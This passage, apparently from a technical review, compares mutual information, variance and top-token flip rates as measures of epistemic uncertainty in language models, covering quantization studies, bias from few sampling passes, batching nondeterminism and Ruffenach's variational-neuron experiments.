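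The same disturbance can therefore cause very different flip rates on different inputs. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) rounded the weights of a 421-million-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text to four bits. This changed 4.3% of its choices on questions like those in its training data and 21.4% on questions from public benchmarks. They attribute much of the difference to smaller margins on the benchmark questions, 59% of which had margins below one nat, compared with only 4% of the questions like those in the training data.

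### Total variation and flips in 802 altered models

Felicio's October 2026 study shows how flips relate to measures of the whole distribution. She made 802 altered copies of 19 language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The nine types of alteration included rounding weights, setting some to zero and removing whole layers. In 73 copies, she added random normal noise to the weights, which is close to what happens in a stochastic pass. The other alterations were mostly deterministic, but each copy gives one perturbed prediction per position, as a single stochastic pass would.

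Each copy scored the same text as its original under teacher forcing. At every position, Felicio recorded whether the top token had changed and computed the KL divergence, with the original first, and the total variation:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_v |p(v) − q(v)|

Total variation is the amount of probability that must move between tokens to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0.4 for the two kinds of pass in context B, because the first token's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55 and the second token gains the difference.

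Averaged over a text, the flip rate was close to the total variation. The ratio of flip rate to total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies, so an average total variation of 0.04 typically meant that about 4.2% of the top tokens changed.

This is an empirical regularity that the definitions do not guarantee. They guarantee only that a flip requires a total variation of at least half the probability gap between the top two tokens. To close that gap, the top token must lose probability, the second must gain it, or both, and neither change can exceed the total variation. Felicio used this to derive an upper limit on the flip rate of a whole text. The copies' flip rate was typically only 16% of that limit.

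The case of two competing tokens helps explain why the ratio is near one. A small shift Δ in the margin moves about p(1 − p)|Δ| of probability between them, where p is the leader's probability. This is 0.25|Δ| at a tie and 0.045|Δ| at a margin of 3 nats. If margins of every size are equally common, the average over the text is ½ρ|Δ|, which is also the formula for the flip rate.

Real text differs from this case in two ways that largely cancel out. Small margins are more common than large ones, which raises the number of flips per unit of total variation. Tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which adds to the total variation but usually doesn't cause a flip.

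The ratio can be far from one when an alteration mainly changes how sharp the distribution is. In Khan and Tiwari's model, the median ratio on familiar questions was 0.92 for weight rounding but 0.07 for removing layers. Removing the top six of 28 layers made the probabilities much flatter but changed only 0.9% of the choices on those questions. On the benchmark questions, where near ties were common, the median ratio for weight rounding was 1.83.

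Dividing all logits by the same positive number changes the probabilities but not their order. If noise varied only this divisor from pass to pass, it would raise mutual information and variance but leave the flip rate at zero.

### Flips and the square root of KL divergence

Doubling a small disturbance doubles the shift in the margin, so the flip rate doubles too. KL divergence roughly quadruples, because it has its minimum at zero disturbance and rises quadratically from there. The flip rate should therefore grow as the square root of KL:

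flip rate ≈ κ √KL

Felicio tested this by fitting the exponent instead of assuming it was ½. The average exponents ranged from 0.48 on Wikipedia passages to 0.53 on school arithmetic. The square-root formula fit the data well for KL values between about 0.001 and 0.25 nats. Above 0.25 nats, the flip rate rose faster than the formula predicts until almost every token had changed.

The conversion factor κ ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 across 54 combinations of model and text collection, so an average KL of 0.01 nats could correspond to a flip rate anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7%. Even within a single model, changing the text collection altered κ by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6.

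Most of this spread arises because researchers average KL over tokens before taking the square root. Two texts of 100 tokens show the problem:

| KL at each token (nats) | Average KL | Square root of average KL | Average of the square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 at all 100 tokens | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 at ten tokens, 0 at the other 90 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.032 |

If the chance of a flip at each token grows with the square root of that token's KL, the flip rate follows the last column. The second text would then have about a third as many flips as the first, although both have the same average KL. Under this assumption, concentrating the same total KL in a few tokens always lowers the flip rate, by Jensen's inequality.

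To measure the concentration, Felicio divided the average of the square roots by the square root of the average. This ratio is 1 for the first text in the table and 0.32 for the second. In her data, it was 0.38 on school arithmetic and 0.75 on Wikipedia passages. In the arithmetic, most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence. Differences in the ratio explained 70% of the variance in the logarithm of the conversion factor.

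Total variation avoids the problem because, at each token, it is proportional to the disturbance when the disturbance is small. Felicio compared pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%, with the two copies coming from different models and texts. The copy with more flips had the lower KL in 10.8% of these pairs and the lower total variation in 1.3%. When both copies came from the same model and texts, KL ranked 99.8% of the pairs correctly.

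### From KL divergence to mutual information

Mutual information (MI) is an average KL divergence, so the flip rate between passes should grow roughly as the square root of MI when the noise is small. This is an inference from Felicio's results, but she did not measure MI or compare stochastic passes with one another.

A simplified model shows what to expect. Suppose that two tokens compete at every position, that margins between 0 and 10 nats are all equally common, and that each pass adds independent normal noise with standard deviation s to every margin. For small s, the averages over the text are approximately:

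| Noise, s (nats) | MI (nats) | Flips against a noise-free run | Flips between two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00025 | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| 0.4 | 0.004 | 1.6% | 2.3% |

Each doubling of the noise doubles the top-1 flip rates and quadruples the mutual information. The flip rate between two noisy passes is √2 times the rate between a noisy pass and the noise-free run, because the two noisy passes each have their own noise.

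Repeated passes differ from compressed models in ways that could weaken this relation:

- **The direction of KL.** Felicio put the original distribution first, while MI puts each pass first and the mean prediction second. The order hardly matters for small noise but can matter a lot for large noise.
- **The reference.** Felicio compared each copy with an actual model. The mean prediction is an average that no single run need produce, and its top token can differ from that of the noise-free run.
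- **The symmetry of the noise.** The flip formula assumes that noise favours the runner-up as often as the leader. In Felicio's data this was almost exactly true, with a median of 50.4% of shifts favouring the runner-up at positions with small margins. In Khan and Tiwari's model, however, four-bit rounding lowered margins by about 0.4 nats overall. If dropout lowered margins in a similar way, it would cause extra flips against a noise-free run, even if the passes agreed with one another.

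Averaging MI over a text creates the same problem as averaging KL. Even if the square-root relationship holds for each text, the conversion factor probably varies between texts, so no single factor converts MI into a flip rate for all of them.

### When the three measures disagree

The square-root relation comes from averaging over many positions with different margins. At a single position, MI and the flip rate can conflict, with one high and the other low. The table shows contexts A to C, whose MI values come from the earlier calculations, and two cases involving surnames. Variance is summed over the vocabulary, and the flip rate is the chance that two fresh passes have different top tokens.

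| Pass distributions, half the passes each | MI (nats) | Summed variance | Flip rate | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.51/0.49 and 0.49/0.51 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 50% | Near tie; the passes barely differ |
| B: 0.95/0.05 and 0.55/0.45 | 0.119 | 0.08 | 0% | Same choice, very different confidence |
| C: 0.9/0.1 and 0.1/0.9 | 0.368 | 0.32 | 50% | Confident passes contradict each other |
| "the" at 0.9 in every pass; the rest over 100 surnames, different in each half | 0.069 | 0.00005 | 0% | Same choice, different alternatives |
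| All the probability over 100 surnames, different in each half, one name slightly ahead | 0.693 | 0.005 | 50% | Complete disagreement, spread over many tokens |

In context A, the margin is only 0.04 nats in either direction, so tiny changes decide which token comes first. The flip rate is the same as in context C, where each pass gives its favourite nine times the probability of the alternative. Reporting the margins in the passes along with the flip rate would distinguish the two cases. (Exact ties make the count depend on how software breaks them, a problem of numerical precision.)

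The flips in context A may be harmless if both tokens are good continuations, and a near tie is weak evidence that the passes disagree about the facts. But a flip can still change what follows. Xu and colleagues describe an arithmetic problem in which the quantized model had a near tie between two positions to fill next. The full-precision model started a new line and subtracted one number at a time, reaching the correct answer of 6,277. The quantized model wrote a single equation, added two numbers incorrectly and answered 7,277.

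Context B is the opposite case. A system that always writes the top token would produce the same token on every pass, so a flip rate of zero correctly describes its output. If the system instead acted only when the top probability exceeded 0.9, it would act on half the passes. The flip rate would still be zero, but MI and variance would both reflect this variation.

When the passes disagree about which of many surnames comes next, the summed variance stays low because the disputed probability is spread across many tokens. If "the" is still the top prediction in every pass, the flip rate is zero, and only mutual information reflects the disagreement. If only surnames are possible, mutual information and the flip rate are both high.

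### What a single pass already shows

If flips mostly occur at small margins, one pass should be enough to predict where many of them will be. *Precision on Demand* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on 150 school arithmetic problems. A version with 8-bit weights wrote the solutions, then a 4-bit version was run on the same text and the top tokens were compared. The top token flipped at 3.79% of 36,724 positions, and the average KL divergence was 0.0203 nats. Dividing the flip rate by the square root of that KL gives 0.27, well within Felicio's range for κ.

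The entropy and the margin of the 4-bit prediction were good indicators of flips, with an AUROC of 92.8% for entropy and 95.9% for margin. Among the 2.6% of tokens with the smallest margins, 46.7% flipped.

Khan and colleagues also looked at how much of the total change fell within the most uncertain tokens:

| Tokens selected | Share of all flips | Share of total KL |
|---|---|---|
| 14.7% with the smallest margins | 94% | 54% |
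| 14.9% with the highest entropy | 78% | 59% |

Margin identifies more of the flips than entropy does because it measures the gap that noise must close to change the top token. Entropy can be high even when small noise would not change the top token. In the earlier example, where one token has a probability of 0.15 and a thousand rivals share the rest, entropy is 6.29 nats but the margin is 5.2 nats. Two tokens tied at 0.5 have an entropy of only 0.69 nats, yet the slightest noise can change which one ranks first. Entropy identifies slightly more of the total KL because KL also includes changes among less probable tokens.

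Flips were more common near the start of the solutions. When the 4-bit version wrote its own text, it differed from the 8-bit version within the first three tokens in at least half of the problems. If flips had been independent and equally likely at every token, about half of the solutions would still have matched after 18 tokens. Many of the early differences are probably differences in wording, since a solution can begin in many ways. In one problem, the 8-bit version continued "Billy" with "helps" and the 4-bit version with "can".

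These results weaken the case for using the flip rate alone to measure epistemic uncertainty. After rounding to four bits, nearly all flips occurred among the 29% of tokens with the smallest margins, so counting flips mostly identified near ties that were already visible in a single pass. Small random noise in a trained model will probably have a similar effect. Separately trained models may behave differently, because two of them can predict different tokens, each by a wide margin. Such a flip indicates a conflict that is not visible in either model's prediction alone.

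## Number of passes, numerical noise and repeatability

Mutual information (MI), variance and the flip rate differ from one set of random passes to the next, even on the same text, and small sets give MI values that are too low on average. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic can also change a prediction, even with the deliberate noise switched off. Without knowing the size of these effects, a user can't tell whether a difference between two positions reflects a difference in epistemic uncertainty.

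### Why few passes give too little MI

MI from M passes cannot exceed ln M, and it is usually too low even well below this limit. The mean of M passes differs by chance from the mean of unlimited passes, which lowers its entropy on average. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) explains the same effect for frequencies counted in a sample: entropy is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the average entropy of the samples is at most the entropy of the full distribution. The other term in MI, the average entropy of the individual passes, has no such bias to offset this.

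The second-order expansion that linked MI to variance also gives the size of the error. If the passes are independent, the mean of M of them has a variance of Var(p_k)/M for token k. With μ for the mean prediction from unlimited passes and MI_∞ for the corresponding MI,

E[H(p̄)] ≈ H(μ) − (1/M) · ½ Σ_k Var(p_k)/μ_k ≈ H(μ) − MI_∞/M

Subtracting the average entropy of the passes gives

E[MI] ≈ MI_∞ (M − 1)/M

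Multiplying the estimate by M/(M − 1) removes this bias:

| Passes, M | Upper limit, ln M (nats) | Expected share of MI_∞ | Correction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 50% | 2 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 67% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 90% | 1.11 |
| 30 | 3.40 | 97% | 1.03 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 99% | 1.01 |

In context C, half of all possible passes give 0.9/0.1 and the other half give 0.1/0.9, so MI_∞ is 0.368 nats. Two random passes agree half the time, which gives an MI of zero, and differ otherwise, which gives 0.368. The average is 0.184, half of MI_∞. With ten passes the average is 0.335, and the correction raises this to 0.372, about 1% too high.

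The correction doesn't affect the ranking of positions if every position has the same number of passes, but it matters when comparing values across studies. Sengupta and colleagues' average of 0.049 for GPT2-XL came from three passes, so unlimited passes would have given about 0.074.

### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that the passes are independent and that their predictions are close together. Dropout passes normally meet the first condition because their masks are drawn independently (*Multi-level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification*, 2026). *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses the correction to compare ensembles of different sizes. The correction is only approximate there because, as Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo acknowledge, the ensemble members are not generally independent draws from one distribution.

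The second condition can fail badly. Suppose each pass puts all its probability on one surname, and a thousand surnames are equally likely. MI_∞ is then ln 1,000, or 6.91 nats. Ten passes will almost always produce ten different surnames and an MI of 2.30 nats, which the correction raises only to 2.56.

A small number of passes can also miss rare disagreement. If one pass in a hundred contradicts the rest, ten passes will miss it 90% of the time. The estimated MI is then zero, and multiplying it by 1.11 doesn't change that. Wimmer and colleagues warn that ensembles of five to ten networks will undersample such rare predictions, and that this mainly affects the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. In their experiments, however, the overall patterns were fairly similar across ensemble sizes.

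Plotting the estimate against 1/M for several values of M can show whether the correction is reasonable. If the points curve, the simple correction is unreliable. *ML-PWS* (2025), which estimates MI between time series, makes this plot and extends the line to 1/M = 0. The bias in that method is upward, but the same plot works for a downward bias. For context C, a line through the average values for two and ten passes reaches 0.373 nats at 1/M = 0, close to the true 0.368.

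The MI needs no correction when the M models are the whole population of interest. If a developer has five models and wants to know how much those five disagree, the uncorrected MI is exact.

### Scatter at a single position

The same factor, M/(M − 1), corrects the variance of a token's probability. For independent passes, the corrected variance is correct on average, however far apart the predictions are. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by M − 1 instead of M already applies this correction. NumPy divides by M by default and PyTorch by M − 1, so it is easy to apply the correction twice or not at all.

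Bias-corrected estimates still vary from one set of passes to the next. If a token's probability is roughly normally distributed across passes, the standard error of its corrected variance over M passes is √(2/(M − 1)) times the true variance. MI has about the same relative error when two tokens hold nearly all the probability and their probabilities differ little between passes, because it is then nearly proportional to the variance.

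For a flip rate f measured against a fixed reference, such as a noise-free run, each pass either flips or doesn't. The standard error is therefore binomial:

SE = √(f(1 − f)/M)

| Passes, M | Relative error of variance | Standard error of a 25% flip rate | Highest flip rate consistent with no flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47% | 13.7 points | 26% |
| 30 | 26% | 7.9 points | 9.5% |
| 100 | 14% | 4.3 points | 3.0% |

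With ten passes, the bias in MI is about 10%, but the scatter at one position is almost five times as large. Halving the scatter takes about four times as many passes.

The last column of the table is needed because the binomial formula gives a standard error of zero when no pass flips. But a position with a true flip rate of 26% would show no flips in ten passes about 5% of the time.

The binomial formula doesn't apply directly to the other two kinds of flip rate. When passes are compared with the mean prediction, that reference is computed from the same passes, so it can change from one set to the next. When passes are compared with each other, ten passes form 45 pairs, but each pass belongs to nine of them, so the pairs are not independent.

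Researchers often choose M by increasing it until average scores stop changing much. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026), a study of brain-tumour diagnosis, tried 10 to 100 dropout passes and defined a sufficient number as one beyond which average uncertainty changed little. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) used 200 passes and reported that using 50 or 500 instead made no significant difference to its results.

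This criterion is sensible for an average over many inputs, where much of the scatter cancels out, but too lenient for single tokens. Going from 50 to 500 passes should raise average MI by only about 2%, yet the error at a single position with 50 passes is around 20%. The mean prediction can also converge in relatively few passes while the variance needs more, as in *Surrogate Modelling of Proton Dose with Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Quantification* (2025).

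### Ties caused by rounding

Some flips come from the computer's arithmetic, not from missing knowledge. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory by storing numbers less precisely. Between 16 and 32, the format can represent only multiples of 0.125. If two tokens have logits of 20.00 and 20.05, both are stored as 20, and the software has to break the tie by an arbitrary rule, such as vocabulary order.

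In Felicio's October 2026 study, possible logits were spaced 0.0625 to 0.25 nats apart. When the models generated text by choosing the most probable token, the top two tokens were exactly tied at a median of 1.16% of steps (range 0.15% to 6.21%).

These shares are large compared with the effect of weak noise. In the simplified model of competing tokens, noise of 0.1 nats flipped only 0.4% of top tokens compared with a noise-free run. Not every tie produces a flip, but Felicio found that ties caused most of the flips under the smallest disturbances. She therefore recomputed the final layer in 32-bit arithmetic for all her analyses of margins. This separates logits that bfloat16 would round to the same value, although rounding in the earlier layers remains.

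### Different results from the same text

Batching is another source of flips. Software usually processes several texts together, and the batch size can change the order in which the software adds numbers. The order matters because computers round after each step. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), tested this by asking a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the same question 1,000 times. Although the model always chose the most probable token, it produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens" and eight as "New York City". When the company used software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a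 separate speed test with a smaller model, this software took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Numerical noise between identical requests comes mainly from changes in batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server. A common explanation is that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines shows that this is not the main cause, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical results.

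*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) measured how often batching changes the top token at a given position, counting only positions where both runs had the same preceding text. Across five models and three sets of mathematics and programming problems, batching changed between 0.3% and 1.3% of top tokens.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, used fixed texts throughout, as teacher forcing does. They ran a small Qwen2.5 model on each text alone and then in a batch of 32:

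| Number format | Typical change in the margin (nats) | Flips at 32,640 positions |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 (16 bits) | 0.084 | 320 (0.98%) |
| float16 (16 bits, finer steps) | 0.011 | 45 (0.14%) |
| float32 (32 bits) | 0.00001 | 0 |

Rounding affects MI too. If the margin between two evenly matched tokens varied by 0.084 nats from pass to pass, MI would be about 0.0009 nats, more than four times its value in context A. MI values this small may therefore reflect only rounding error. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that the spread reported across repeated runs mixes the model's own uncertainty with numerical error, so it can greatly overstate that uncertainty.

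A researcher can easily introduce this problem by accident, for example by running 30 noisy copies of a text as one batch and then running the noise-free model on the text alone. Some of the flips between them could come from the difference in batch size. Putting the noise-free text in a batch of the same size avoids this.

A quick test can also miss the problem, because a result at one text length does not carry over to another. With texts of 512 tokens, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no change at any batch size they tried. With 384 tokens, a batch of 32 changed nothing, but batches of 8 and 16 changed about 54% of the margins. They attribute this to how the software chooses its calculations for each input size.

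### A repeatability check

A few steps are enough to separate deliberate noise from numerical error and to estimate how many passes a task needs:

1. Switch the noise off and run the same texts repeatedly, using the text lengths and batch sizes of the real experiment. Compute all three measures. The results are the floor that noisy passes have to exceed.
2. Switch the noise on, run M independent passes and split them at random into two halves.
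3. Compute each measure at every position in both halves. Rank the positions by each measure and compare the two rankings.
4. Add passes until the rankings agree well enough for the task and the highest-ranked positions stop changing.

If the batch size never varies, the noise floor should usually be exactly zero. As a control, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran each text alone twice and found no flips in any valid run. A floor above zero points to numerical error or to dropout left on by mistake.

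A rank correlation, which is 1 when both halves put the positions in the same order, is a convenient summary for step 3. When most tokens are routine, the correlation can be high because the halves agree on which tokens those are, even if they disagree on which are the most uncertain. If a system will flag the top 5% of positions, it is more useful to count how many positions are in the top 5% of both halves.

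*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) used MI to choose training examples, and different runs picked very different examples because the MI estimates were random. Estimates from Monte Carlo dropout also fell within a fairly narrow range, where small errors can easily change how the examples rank.

The number of passes needed can differ between measures. With ten passes, each half has five, so a flip rate against a noise-free run can take only six values and many positions will tie. MI and variance can distinguish those positions, although the resulting order may be mostly random variation. Agreement between halves also doesn't reveal the downward bias in MI, because the bias affects both halves equally. The plot of MI against 1/M is a better check for this bias.

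The flip rate is still useful for judging how far to trust a single pass. At a flip rate of 25%, a system that relies on one random pass will get a different top token from the mean prediction a quarter of the time. But a low flip rate doesn't show that MI has converged. In context B, the top token never changes, yet the MI estimate from two passes is zero in half of all runs and 0.119 nats in the other half.

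Perfectly repeatable scores can still be wrong. More passes give a more precise estimate of the disagreement that a particular kind of noise produces, but that disagreement may not reflect missing knowledge. In the earlier example of a single weight trained with dropout, more passes would only give a more precise estimate of a spread that is far too wide. And if every pass incorrectly gives "Norway" a probability of 0.99 after "Vänern is the largest lake in", all three measures will stay at zero regardless of the number of passes, because every pass makes the same error.

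## All three measures in one language model: the variational-neuron experiments

In March 2026, Ruffenach reported mutual information (MI), conditional variance and flip rates for small language models with randomness built into their neurons. The models train with this randomness from the start, which avoids the problem of switching on dropout in a network trained without it. His figures also allow a comparison of the three measures on real text instead of invented contexts.

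### A neuron that samples its own state

An ordinary neuron gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. Ruffenach's variational neuron, EVE (short for Elemental Variational Expanse), uses its input to compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution. On each pass, it draws an internal state from that distribution,

z = μ + σε

where ε is a fresh random number from a standard normal distribution, and converts z into its output. If σ shrinks to zero, the neuron becomes an ordinary one.

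Training keeps this distribution close to a second normal distribution, the neuron's prior. Ruffenach (2026), in *Variational Distributional Neuron*, introduced the neuron with a single number as its state and a fixed prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The neurons in the language models learn their priors, and the mean of each prior depends on the neuron's own recent states. With μ_p and σ_p for the prior, the KL divergence for a single-number state is

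KL = ln(σ_p/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ_p)²] / (2σ_p²) − ½

The training objective adds β times this divergence to the usual prediction loss. For a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a neuron with μ = 0 has a divergence of zero at σ = 1 and 1.81 nats at σ = 0.1. The penalty therefore discourages very small values of σ, while the prediction loss pushes σ down wherever noise makes predictions worse. A larger β gives the penalty more weight relative to the prediction loss.

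Another term keeps the average squared mean of the states, which Ruffenach calls latent energy, within a chosen range. If this energy is too low, the states carry little information about the text, and if it is too high, the network becomes unstable. In one run on 10,000 examples, the latent energy of the third layer reached 551. A stabilised version reduced it to 14 and predicted almost equally well, with a loss of 4.821 nats compared with 4.816.

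Ruffenach calls the distribution of z a posterior, as is usual for this type of model. This distribution describes a neuron's state given the current text, whereas the posterior that justifies interpreting MI as epistemic uncertainty describes the weights given the training data.

### The stories and the baseline

The language model is a compact Transformer in which variational neurons replace the feed-forward parts and attention works as usual. It reads text from WritingPrompts, a collection of story prompts and the stories people wrote in response, under teacher forcing. The baseline has the same overall architecture with ordinary feed-forward neurons. In the main comparison, Ruffenach trained both models for five epochs (complete passes through the training data) on the same examples, about 19,925 in all, with a fifth held out for testing:

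| Main comparison | Variational | Deterministic |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss (nats per token) | 4.675 | 4.812 |
| Average loss on the hardest tokens (nats) | 11.82 | 12.14 |
| Calibration error | 0.0511 | 0.0355 |
| MI (nats) | 0.1362 | About 0 |
| Flip rate | 24.5% | 0% |

The baseline has no internal noise, so it scores zero by construction in the last two rows, and those rows can't show which model is better. The variational model's loss is 0.137 nats lower, which amounts to giving the correct token about 15% more probability. Its calibration is worse, meaning the probability it gives its top token is further from how often that token is right. With only 2,000 examples, however, the variational model had the lower calibration error, at 0.0444 against 0.0603.

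The lower loss may have little to do with representing uncertainty. The baseline did best after its third epoch and then overfitted. Its loss on held-out text rose from 4.78 to 5.02 nats by the fifth epoch, while the variational model was still improving when training stopped. Adding noise during training is a standard way to reduce overfitting, so a baseline with dropout would have been a harder test. It would also have given non-zero scores to compare with the variational neurons' scores.

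Averaging the passes probably helps too. If the mean prediction is roughly calibrated, the loss of a single random pass should exceed that of the mean prediction by about the MI, which is 0.14 nats here. That would cancel the variational model's whole advantage over the baseline. In a separate evaluation, the variational model beat the baseline by 0.122 nats, but Ruffenach does not state whether its noise was on.

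Even the noise-free baseline scored 4.780 in one evaluation and 4.812 in the other, so the two evaluations are not interchangeable. They probably covered different text or averaged over it differently.

Ruffenach does not report repeated training runs for the language models, so it is unclear how much the results would vary by chance. He did repeat runs on other tasks, and the variational neuron was not consistently better. *Exploring the Dimensions of a Variational Neuron* (Ruffenach, 2026) reports a mean squared error of 0.198 for the variational neuron and 0.305 for the deterministic model when predicting the strength of concrete. The deterministic model did clearly better at forecasting exchange rates, with an error of 0.099 against 0.180.

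### Comparing the measures across five runs

Ruffenach reports MI and flip rates for five variational models, and a figure for conditional variance for three of them:

| Run | Training examples | MI (nats) | Conditional variance | Flip rate | Flip rate / √MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0k examples | At most 2,000 | 0.1830 | 0.00144 | 0.3288 | 0.77 |
| 10.0k examples, stabilised | 8,000 | 0.1687 | – | 0.2852 | 0.69 |
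| Main comparison | 15,900 | 0.1362 | – | 0.2454 | 0.66 |
| Run A | 17,900 | 0.1188 | 0.00209 | 0.2757 | 0.80 |
| Run B | 17,900 | 0.1168 | 0.00173 | 0.2549 | 0.75 |

Ruffenach does not compare the measures with one another. The last column and the calculations in the rest of this subsection use his figures but do not appear in his paper.

He also doesn't give the number of passes, M, or the formulas for MI, variance and flips, all of which are needed to interpret the scores. A small M lowers MI, so the ranking of the runs by MI is reliable only if M was the same for all of them.

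The models use GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a variance averaged over the vocabulary could not exceed about 0.00002. The reported variances are 70 to 105 times higher, so they are probably sums over the vocabulary or variances of a single token.

Variance is lowest in the run with the highest MI. Suppression of variance for improbable tokens can explain this. If the reported values are sums, dividing 2 × MI by the variance gives a rough average of 1/μ, where μ is a token's mean probability and each token counts in proportion to its variance:

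| Run | 2 × MI / variance | Corresponding probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0k examples | 254 | 0.4% |
| Run A | 114 | 0.9% |
| Run B | 135 | 0.7% |

Much of the disagreement would then be over tokens with probabilities below 1%. The model trained on 2,000 examples also made the vaguest predictions, with a perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) of 198, compared with 114 for run A and 112 for run B. Suppression would therefore have lowered its variance the most. This explanation fits the figures, but three figures are weak evidence for it.

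The flip rate divided by the square root of MI stays between 0.66 and 0.80, roughly as the square-root relation predicts. This is weak support, because MI varies by a factor of less than 1.6. Fitting the exponent to the five runs gives 0.43, with a standard error of 0.21, so the data cannot rule out that the flip rate is proportional to MI or unrelated to it. The model in the main comparison has a higher MI than run A but a lower flip rate.

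The ratios are higher than the conversion factors of 0.13 to 0.57 that Felicio found when she compared altered models with their originals. This may be because the top token in these small models is seldom much more probable than the next, so noise can easily change it. Ruffenach may also have compared passes with one another instead of with a noise-free run. Dividing by √2 to allow for this would lower the ratios to between 0.47 and 0.57.

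For the main comparison, Ruffenach also reports an "epistemic ratio" of 2.81%, again without giving a formula. If the ratio is MI divided by the entropy of the mean prediction, that entropy is about 4.85 nats, which is plausible for a model with a loss of 4.67. About 97% of the model's uncertainty would then count as aleatoric.

That share is hard to believe for a model with so little training. Between the 2.0k run and run A, the average loss of the mean prediction fell by 0.65 nats, from 5.47 to 4.82, which is more than three times the MI of the 2.0k run. Some of the drop may come from other changes to the model or from different test stories, but training evidently removed much more uncertainty than the disagreement between passes had indicated.

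### Less disagreement with more data?

MI falls at every step as the number of training examples rises, which is how a measure of epistemic uncertainty should behave. Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, prove that the MI between a model's output and its weights does so on average, if the weights follow the exact posterior. Let Y be the outcome to predict and Y′ a new observation. The expected fall in MI after observing Y′ is

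I(Y; Y′) − I(Y; Y′ | θ)

The second term is zero because the two outcomes are independent once the weights θ are known. The first term is the information that one outcome gives about the other, which is never negative. A particular observation can still raise MI, for example by contradicting what the model had learned.

The proof does not cover variational neurons, which have random states rather than random weights. Ruffenach's runs also differ in more than the amount of data. The 2.0k run and the stabilised 10.0k run used an extra modification to the third layer. The first layer had 62% of the weight in the final prediction in the 2.0k run and 91% to 94% in the other four runs. Larger training sets can mean more training steps, so the falling MI may partly reflect longer training.

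The other measures do not show the same trend. The flip rate is higher in runs A and B than in the main comparison, which had less training data. Conditional variance is higher in both runs than in the 2.0k run. Variance alone would suggest that training on about nine times as much data had increased the model's epistemic uncertainty.

Better-controlled experiments have also given mixed results. In *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, MI usually fell with more data, but there were clear exceptions. It also fell as the models grew, although larger models should have more epistemic uncertainty when the data stay the same. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) reports that, for both ensembles and dropout, MI fell steadily with more data on handwritten digits but changed irregularly on photographs. Large models trained on few photographs had unexpectedly low MI. Fellaji and colleagues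 blame poor approximations of the posterior, not MI itself.

A larger network can have less spread for a reason unrelated to knowledge. In *Stochastic Neural Networks with Infinite Width are Deterministic*, Ziyin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied networks with enough capacity to fit their training data exactly. They proved that, for squared loss, the variance of an optimally trained network's predictions on that data tends to zero as its noisy layer gets wider. A wide layer can hold many noisy copies of the same signal, whose errors cancel out. The theorem does not directly apply to Ruffenach's models, which use log loss and a KL penalty, but it is a reason for caution in comparing scores between networks of different sizes. To isolate the effect of data, he would need to train one configuration on several amounts of text, with repeated runs for each.

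### Noisy states and uncertain weights

Ruffenach describes the non-zero scores as "a genuine epistemic signal". But Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) treated the same kind of randomness as aleatoric in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*. Their networks have two sources of randomness, a distribution over the weights and a random internal input z. They count only uncertainty about the weights as epistemic, because more data can reduce it but cannot remove the randomness of z. Their epistemic term is the MI between the outcome and the weights, calculated after averaging each weight setting's predictions over z. Ruffenach's models have one fixed set of weights after training, so under this definition the epistemic term is zero and the entire 0.1362 nats is aleatoric.

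In one of Depeweg and colleagues' examples, an outcome follows one of two curves with equal probability, and z lets the network represent both. Similarly, when a language model continues a story from "The door opened and", a neuron's state might favour "a" on one pass and "she" on another, although both are good continuations.

The training procedure makes this less likely if it scores each pass separately, as it does in Ruffenach's forecasting experiments. Suppose "a" and "she" are equally common. A pass that gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 1.20 nats, whereas an even split has 0.69. Scoring passes separately therefore pushes each one toward the even split, and the disagreement that remains may be mostly noise that the KL penalty preserves. That disagreement would be a poor measure of aleatoric uncertainty, but it would not be epistemic either.

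Duplicating the training data is a simple test of whether the spread from dropout behaves like that of a posterior. A posterior would treat the copies as additional observations and become narrower. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) point out in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the spread from dropout is the same whether a network has seen a dataset once or many times, though they call the example somewhat contrived. Duplication leaves the average loss, and therefore the best weights, unchanged.

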